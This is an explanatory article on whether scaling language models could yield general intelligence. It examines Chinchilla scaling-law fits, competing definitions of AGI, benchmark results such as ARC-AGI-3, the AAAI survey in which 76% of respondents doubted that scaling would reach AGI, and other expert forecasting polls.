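# Can Scaling Language Models Produce General Intelligence? The Expert Surveys, the Symbol Grounding Argument and the Disputed Capabilities

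## What is being scaled, and what general intelligence would mean

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Over the past several years, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers have made these models much more capable, largely by building bigger ones, training them on more text and using more computing power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether scaling language models further can produce one.

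Some of that disagreement comes from two loosely defined terms. "Scaling" can mean training a bigger model on more text with the same method as before. It can also mean using more computing power for everything developers now do with a model, including several steps that were rare in 2020. "AGI" has at least four meanings in current use, and a system can satisfy one and fall short of another. So a person who doubts that scaling will lead to AGI could be making any of several claims, and an experiment that refutes one may not affect the others.

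### From predicting text to running agents

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, a model that receives "The capital of France is" assigns a probability to every token it knows, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris" and far less to "located". Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A large model has many billions of parameters.

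The measure of error in this training is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. It cannot reach zero, because most sentences have several reasonable continuations and even a perfect predictor could not know which one the writer chose.

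Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce good results rather than to predict the next token of human-written text. The model attempts tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

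Developers can also use computing power after training, for example by having a model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Computing power used at this stage is called inference compute. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Its output triggers an action, such as a web search or a program run, the result comes back as new input, and the model continues from there.

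### The scaling law

Pretraining has an unusually regular relation between resources and error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the lowest possible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, because even a perfectly trained model of that size would fall short of an ideal predictor. The term with D is the penalty for training on a limited sample in a limited number of steps. Both exponents are small, so the returns diminish. Halving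 the size penalty takes about eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these numbers the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. This takes about 100 times as much training compute, since compute is roughly proportional to N times D. The total loss falls only slightly because no model can remove 1.69 of it, but the part that can shrink halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again.

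The constants are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their results differed significantly from the originals for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to bias the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The re-estimate is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

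| Fit | Parameters and tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 original | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022 original | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

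The general shape is the same, and with the new numbers the reducible part falls by slightly more than half. But the floor moved by about 0.13, as much as the gain the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so the law gives only a rough estimate of how far we are from perfect prediction.

The correction also resolved a discrepancy in the 2022 paper, whose constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter, the ratio their other two methods supported, and the corrected constants are consistent with that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is meant only to minimise training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a small one on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run.

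The formula also implies that the gains from adding parameters alone are soon limited by the supply of text. A model of unlimited size, trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, would have no size penalty, but its loss would still be about 1.85.

### What a predicted loss leaves open

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens and used about the same compute. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The lower loss went with broad improvement, which is the main reason developers care about loss. But the formula can't be used to calculate exam scores, so the researchers had to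 test both models to find the seven-point difference.

Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and the probability a model gives the right token rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The model has in effect acquired the skill, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.00005, and no scaling law is precise enough to detect a change that small. Conversely, a visible drop in loss could come from many small gains in spelling, names and stock phrases.

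On long tasks, a gradual gain in reliability can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, independently, it finishes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. Someone watching only the per-step figure would have little warning of this jump.

Recent test results include jumps of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In 2026 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 62.7% on the test's standard setup. A smooth decline in pretraining loss could underlie this jump, but the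 scores don't establish that it does, because the models differ in much more than their pretraining.

### Narrow and broad scaling

Narrow scaling, which the law of Hoffmann and colleagues describes, means training a larger model on more text with the same next-token objective. Broad scaling means using more computing power for any part of present methods, so it also includes reinforcement learning, inference compute and agents with tools. The evidence for narrow scaling is a fitted formula, with known errors, that predicts a model's loss, while the evidence for broad scaling consists mostly of results from finished systems.

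GPT-6 Astra is a product of the broad kind of scaling. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), and that other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Because all of these changed at once, the finished model's scores cannot show which contributed most.

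The rest of ARC Prize's figures, all for this one model, show how much can depend on what happens after training. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 17.5% on this setup at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. An alternative setup preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. With that setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. Higher spending did not consistently bring higher scores. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% on the standard setup, about twice its score at low effort, and the best standard run was also the cheapest of the six.

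Whether a result of 99.9% is a success for scaling depends on what counts as "present methods". People who include the saved reasoning and the condensed history will say it is, while those who mean only a bigger network trained on more text will say that engineers added something from outside. The same ambiguity makes expert opinion harder to interpret, including the view of the 76% of respondents who told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

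### Four meanings of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a milder version that requires only human-level performance and emphasises doing the tasks more than autonomy.

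The Remote Labor Index is one test of an economic definition. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 equalled or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's release less than a year earlier. That is fast growth but still far from "most" work, even among freelance jobs that a person can do at a computer. The results predate Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks on which its predecessor scored 18.1%. But a benchmark percentage does not measure a share of the economy, and it is hard to say what number would satisfy the charter.

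Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that the economic definition reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Their objection seems fair, since paid work is a poor guide to what a mind can do when employers also care about price, liability and habit. But the economic definition is attractive because outsiders can observe whether somebody would accept the work.

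A second approach starts from human psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence built on a century of test data, and weight each at 10%. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Scores were very uneven across abilities. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models received zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not measure economically valuable know-how or the likely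 pace of automation.

That zero shows a weakness in adding up scores. Under equal weights, a system with perfect marks for everything except memory storage would still reach 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. It is also unclear what should count as memory. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects a newer model running as an agent to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory storage, and OpenAI describes a feature that lets Astra keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. Reynolds regards such aids as a way to fake persistence. Adding a file of notes is scaling in the broad sense, but whether it closes the gap in the cognitive profile depends on whether one counts the file as part of the system.

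ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, and do so as efficiently. What a system already knows counts for little under this definition, since vast training could have supplied it. To get a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play ARC-AGI-3 and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, on the more generous setup, needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it calls the result a major milestone, but it does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks, and ARC Prize had announced in advance that a top score would not be proof. The number of actions in a game is also only one measure of efficiency. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed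 in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

The oldest and most lenient usage of "AGI" requires only generality. On this view, the first large language models qualified despite being barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but too narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because existing models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* sets out a scale with separate axes for breadth and depth of performance. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the scale puts frontier language models on the first rung,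 "Emerging AGI", and reserves "Competent AGI" for something closer to what most people have meant by the term.

GPT-5 therefore counts as AGI for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but scores little more than half on the test used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Aguilera Briones compared definitions more formally. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. He could not decide whether it held under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Because he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, his results are more an illustration than a measurement, and the systems have improved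 considerably since.

Astra, a stronger candidate than earlier models, has revived the argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and, as Fried reported, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize, which had some of the most favourable evidence, declined to make that claim. Both could be right about what the model can do, since they may differ only on what counts as AGI.

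Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models in drafting their text, conclude that ambiguity about what AGI means accounts for some of the disagreement over when it will arrive. Much of the disagreement remains even when the definition is fixed. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different views.

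## What the AAAI survey asked and what it found

The best-known measure of this disagreement is a survey by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI researchers. In the survey, conducted for a report published in March 2025, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Many news outlets cited the figure, often as evidence against language models in particular. The strength of that evidence depends on who answered, how they understood the question and how much has changed since.

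A panel produced the AAAI (2025) report. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Most worked at universities and a few at companies such as Microsoft and Sony. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. Another 15 people contributed to particular chapters. Those who contributed to the AGI chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

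AAAI also surveyed its wider community, and each of the report's 17 chapters includes a short summary of the answers on its topic. The 76% figure is one of these survey results, not a conclusion of the panel. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* confused the survey with the panel by crediting "a panel of hundreds".

### Who answered

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

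The corporate share is about 90 people, and only some of them can have worked for the few companies that train the largest models. It's hard to say whether having few such employees makes the sample better or worse, because they see unpublished results but also have money at stake. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed. Academics who study language models from outside these companies could be among the more confident group.

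AAAI's introduction gives the number of people who responded but not the number invited, so readers cannot work out a response rate. For their own survey, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and reported a response rate of 7.6%. That is low, but it at least shows how many people did not respond. AAAI's 2026 conference drew 10,000 attendees, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), so the 475 respondents are probably a small part of the community that AAAI wanted to hear from.

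Another problem with the number 475 is that respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so it doesn't show how many answered each set. Slightly over 55% (about 262 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% (about 147) answered those on embodied AI, meaning systems with physical bodies, such as robots. The summary for ethics and safety gives no such share, but the number can be estimated from its percentages. Most of them fit a group of 160 people. For example, AAAI reports 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, which match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. So about a third of respondents answered that set.

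It is unclear how many of the 475 respondents answered the AGI questions. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all of them, which would mean that 361 people doubted scaling. If the AGI questions drew only as many people as one of the other topics, the number of doubters was much smaller.

| If AGI drew as many answers as | People answering | People doubting scaling | Doubters as a share of all 475 |
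|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | about 147 | about 112 | 24% |
| Ethics and safety | about 160 | about 122 | 26% |
| Reasoning | about 262 | about 199 | 42% |
| The whole survey | 475 | 361 | 76% |

The 147 people who answered were not a random sample, because they chose to take the survey and then chose this topic. AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI, where 74% of those who answered said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own research. The smaller number of respondents would not by itself undermine the result. With a random sample of 147, the usual margin of error around 76% is about seven percentage points, which still leaves a clear majority.

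It is unclear which way any bias runs in the answers about AGI. The questions may have attracted researchers who take AGI seriously, which would make 76% surprisingly sceptical. They may equally have attracted people who were tired of hearing about AGI and wanted to say so. A breakdown by field or employer would help to separate these possibilities.

### What the question left open

The wording that AAAI reported contains no definition of scaling or of AGI, and no date. Respondents had to supply all three.

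Taken literally, "current AI approaches" covers language models, robots that learn by trial and error, and the logic solvers that engineers use to verify computer chips. On this reading, the 76% doubted that scaling up any existing method would produce AGI. But by early 2025 "scaling" had become closely associated with language models, and some respondents probably had only those in mind.

Even people who were thinking of language models could have answered differently depending on whether they meant narrow or broad scaling. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer were new at the time. AAAI's chapter on reasoning, which cites a January 2025 paper on one such model, mentions "large reasoning models" as research that addresses the weaknesses of language models. One respondent could therefore have counted them as a current approach and another as the kind of new idea that AGI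 would need, so two people with identical expectations might have given opposite answers.

The same is true of systems that combine a language model with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to explicit representations. Researchers had already built such hybrids by 2025, so someone who expected a hybrid to reach AGI could call it either a scaled-up version of current work or a departure from it.

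The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI or agreed test for it. Journalists defined it differently. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, while Live Science described it as systems that learn at least as effectively as people do. Learning as well as a person is the harder standard for a language model, since these models need far more text than anyone could read. A respondent using that standard had more reason for doubt than one thinking about test performance. The question would have made little sense to anyone who agreed with Norvig that AGI had arrived in 2023.

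Because the question gave no date, a researcher who expected scaling to succeed in 2060 might have answered "unlikely" if she thought it was about the near future and "likely" otherwise.

The 76% is the share of respondents who thought scaling was unlikely to succeed, and it reveals little about how probable they thought success was. Suppose everyone in the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 60%. The average would be about 30%, and it would be extraordinary for a government or an investor to ignore a 30% chance of AGI from present methods. If the doubters instead gave it a 2% chance, the average would fall to about 16%. The survey would report 76% in both cases. The published figure also combines "unlikely" with "very unlikely", so readers can't see the split between them, which would best distinguish the two cases.

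### How the press reported it

Some outlets stayed close to the survey's wording. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, kept the phrase "scaling up current approaches". Others narrowed the question. Live Science reported that respondents were doubtful about scaling up large language models, and The Decoder mentioned language models in its headline. TechSpot described scaling as adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to narrow scaling.

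Digital Journal, in its version of the AFP story, used the survey to support Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. The survey does support his claim, at least for respondents who took the question literally, because anyone who thinks that all current approaches together will fail must also think that language models alone will fail. But applying the survey only to language models leaves out the respondents' doubts about other current approaches, so a reader could think the researchers expected a different existing method to succeed.

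Several headlines claimed more than the survey question could support. Live Science and Landymore both used the phrase "dead end". But a respondent could believe that a language model will be the largest component of an AGI and still have to answer "unlikely" because they think it needs a new kind of memory. That person wouldn't consider the technology a dead end. Landymore's article states the question accurately, but people who read only the headline would be misled. The headline also claimed that most researchers think the industry is wasting billions. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member of the panel, said something similar to *New Scientist*, in remarks that TechSpot quoted, but he was speaking for himself and criticising vast spending on scaling without comparable work alongside it.

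The headline of Ticong (2025), *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, made the largest change, saying that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". AAAI's question concerned one route to AGI, and a researcher can doubt that route while still thinking AGI is achievable and even close. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI suggests that at least some of the panel thought AGI achievable. It says that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks for an intelligent embodied agent, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level performance.

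RTInsights gave the same survey almost the opposite headline, *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. Answers to the other AGI questions allowed that reading, since most respondents did not want to halt the pursuit of AGI even though they doubted that current methods would achieve it.

### What else the respondents thought

The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% favoured the direct pursuit. These answers are not evidence about whether scaling will work, because someone who thought AGI was two years away might have been especially keen to put safety first.

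The answers on reasoning bear more directly on scaling. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques an AI system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% put it at half or more. This looks like strong support for the view that neural networks, the technology behind language models, are insufficient by themselves. The full distribution is more even:

| Minimum symbolic share for human-level reasoning | Respondents |
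|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| Around half | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

The middle row is the difference between two figures that AAAI published. The people who chose it account for most of the reported majority, and more respondents gave a low estimate than a high one. The question is also hard to interpret, which makes the middle of the scale a natural choice. If a system is 50% symbolic, the percentage could refer to its computing power, its program code or the number of reasoning steps. For example, when a language model writes a mathematical proof and a small program checks every line, the checker uses almost none of the computing power, but the guarantee of correctness depends entirely on the checker.

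Other answers from the same group fit poorly with a strong commitment to symbolic methods. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% required a guarantee that its results are correct, while 72.5% wanted it to be able to provide explanations. The panel members who wrote the chapter found the low figures interesting and suggested that somebody should better communicate the importance of formal reasoning. They evidently valued formal methods more than many of the people they surveyed.

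The respondents did agree on combining the two traditions. When asked how important it was to integrate learning with reasoning, 76.9% answered 6 or 7 out of 7. This suggests that they wanted more than larger neural networks, but it does not show how much of the symbolic part engineers must build in. A language model that learns to call a logic solver when needed would satisfy many of them.

### The gaps the panel named

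The survey figure comes without reasons, but the panel's chapters supply some. The AGI chapter, in The Decoder's summary, named five weaknesses of the systems of the time:

- long-term planning, or choosing and carrying out a long series of steps towards a goal
- continual learning, or gaining lasting knowledge from new experience after training has finished
- episodic memory, which people use to recall particular events and when they happened
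- causal reasoning, or working out what brings about what
- interaction with the real world, including an understanding of how physical things behave

Other chapters add concerns about correctness. The one on factuality explains that a language model reconstructs an answer from information spread across its parameters rather than looking up a stored fact, and the result can be fluent and false. Developers can reduce such errors by training a model further on a subject, or by having it search for documents before it answers. But searching only helps if the documents are good, and a search of the whole web may return mistakes or even satire. According to the chapter, most scientists were pessimistic about a solution in the near future.

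These gaps differ in how much they count against scaling. Some, such as planning, seem to be matters of degree. Systems in early 2025 could plan a little, and a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete a longer plan, so further scaling might close the gap without any new idea. In that case, doubts about planning depend on how fast models improve, which experiments can measure.

Continual learning looks more like a difference in kind. A standard language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, however large the model is. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, which is consistent with this. Continual learning is probably the clearest case in the panel's list against narrow scaling. It is a weaker case against broad scaling, which lets an agent keep notes, although notes would not capture everything a person gains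 by practising a skill.

The chapter on embodied AI makes a similar argument about causes. It argues that text contains many explicit facts but leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. A system that only reads text or watches video usually learns which things go together, whereas one that acts can change something, observe the result and correct its picture of what causes what. But AAAI concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. An agent that edits a program and runs it again also acts and observes the result, although it learns about software rather than the physical world. Among respondents who answered the questions on embodiment, 52% called robotics useful and only 20% called it essential.

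The panel's worry about reasoning is the least relevant to AGI. AAAI distinguishes sound formal reasoning, which guarantees a correct conclusion if the premises are correct, from reasoning that is merely plausible. It says language models do the plausible kind, and it wants guarantees, especially for systems that act without supervision. Guarantees are sensible for software that controls a power grid, but people do not offer them, and the chapter acknowledges that this kind of reasoning is challenging for humans. If AGI means matching people, a system can reach it while making as many errors as people do.

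Rossi's explanation is broader than any of these. She told IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI still struggled with fundamental reasoning tasks, and that to get near AGI models must "truly understand, not just predict". This treats prediction and understanding as separate. People who expect scaling to succeed usually disagree, arguing that predicting difficult text well may require understanding what it is about. The survey cannot settle that dispute, and neither can the list of gaps, unless somebody specifies what a system with understanding could do that a very good predictor could not.

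### How the answers have aged

Respondents took the survey before the report appeared in March 2025, when GPT-5 did not exist and GPT-6 Astra was about 18 months away. AAAI does not appear to have repeated the survey since. It returned to the AGI chapter in a video discussion between Russell, Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz, which AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced that December. In May 2026 Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, told Association Adviser that the report was "not finished" and that more chapters would follow. The interview still refers to the same 475 respondents.

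Progress since then has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better than the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), but they also underestimated progress. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. This gives some reason to discount the pessimism of early 2025, but the evidence is limited because the experts in Todd's comparison were not the AAAI respondents, and because a method can improve faster than expected and still stall before it reaches AGI.

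Todd's article also helps clarify what "current approaches" meant. In March 2025, the month of the AAAI report, he identified four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent software. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and as of October 2026 they had. All four were already in use when AAAI published its survey, so much of the later progress can fairly be described as scaling approaches that were current then. A respondent who doubted current approaches in this broad sense therefore has more to reconsider than one who doubted only larger models and more text.

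However, nobody can yet say that the 76% were wrong, because the survey question did not define success. Supporters of the opposite view have not defined it either. After the launch of Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Brockman had said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

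## What other polls of experts show

The results of other polls of researchers are more mixed than AAAI's 76%, partly because the questions and respondents were different. Some polls were about whether existing systems are intelligent, and others were about when machines will outperform people, by any method. No other large poll has repeated AAAI's question about scaling, although one included a similar question.

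### Judging the systems of 2024

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, at about the same time as AAAI's poll. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

Respondents from fields as different as linguistics, machine learning and neuroscience largely agreed on what intelligence requires. From a list of ten criteria, 86% chose generalisation (handling new types of data and situations), 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. For each of these three, between 54% and 59% said current systems lacked it. Only 32% said the systems could not solve problems in a familiar domain.

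Judgements about the systems of late 2024 are weak evidence about scaling, because a method that produces poor systems now may produce good ones later. Højer and colleagues therefore also asked about future systems "based on a similar technology", and respondents were less sceptical about those. Evidently, some who would not call a 2024 chatbot intelligent thought a successor of the same kind might be.

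### How wording moved a forecast by 69 years

Polls about dates are harder to interpret, because small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. The clearest example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and appeared in a journal two years later. All had published at one of six leading AI venues, including AAAI's own conference. Their forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but the survey remains useful because it tested for framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers.

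In one question, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from 1,714 people was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each person gave three estimates, and the researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to them, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, but a typical respondent may have given a different date.

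In answer to another question, 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

The two answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the respondents predicted that machines would reach the second point 69 years after the first. A difference between the two groups of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap, since Grace and colleagues assigned many of the questions at random and also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

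They do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the version about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about surgeons and then about jobs even harder to automate may well lead people to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" in general.

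Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked the question. They gave half the respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until each. They gave the other half dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The first group gave machines that can do every task a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years (by about 2040), while the second group gave them a 50% chance within 34 years (by about 2057).

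Non-experts can be much more sensitive than this. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. When the researchers added examples of other unlikely events and their odds, the estimates fell by a factor of almost a million.

AAAI published only one wording of its scaling question, so it is unknown how much a different wording would have changed the 76% figure. For instance, asking respondents for the chance that scaling would succeed by 2050 might have produced quite a different result.

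### Forecasts made in 2026

The most careful recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

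The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

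The question also asks panelists to predict other people's opinions. A panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2032, but expects colleagues to argue about it for ten years, should answer 2042. The reception of GPT-6 Astra suggests that such arguments could be long. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first presentation of the panel, after readers pointed out an error involving another question of this type.

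The experts' date is no earlier than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported from 2023, even though AI had improved greatly in between. The newer definition is also easier to meet in at least two respects, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. Perhaps the need for agreement among panelists pushed the date back. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than people who publish on machine learning.

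It is safer to measure trends by surveying the same people more than once. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Both groups' average forecasts rose slightly, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What people inside an AI company expect

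Employees of AI companies expect much faster progress. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff and a large sample of American adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

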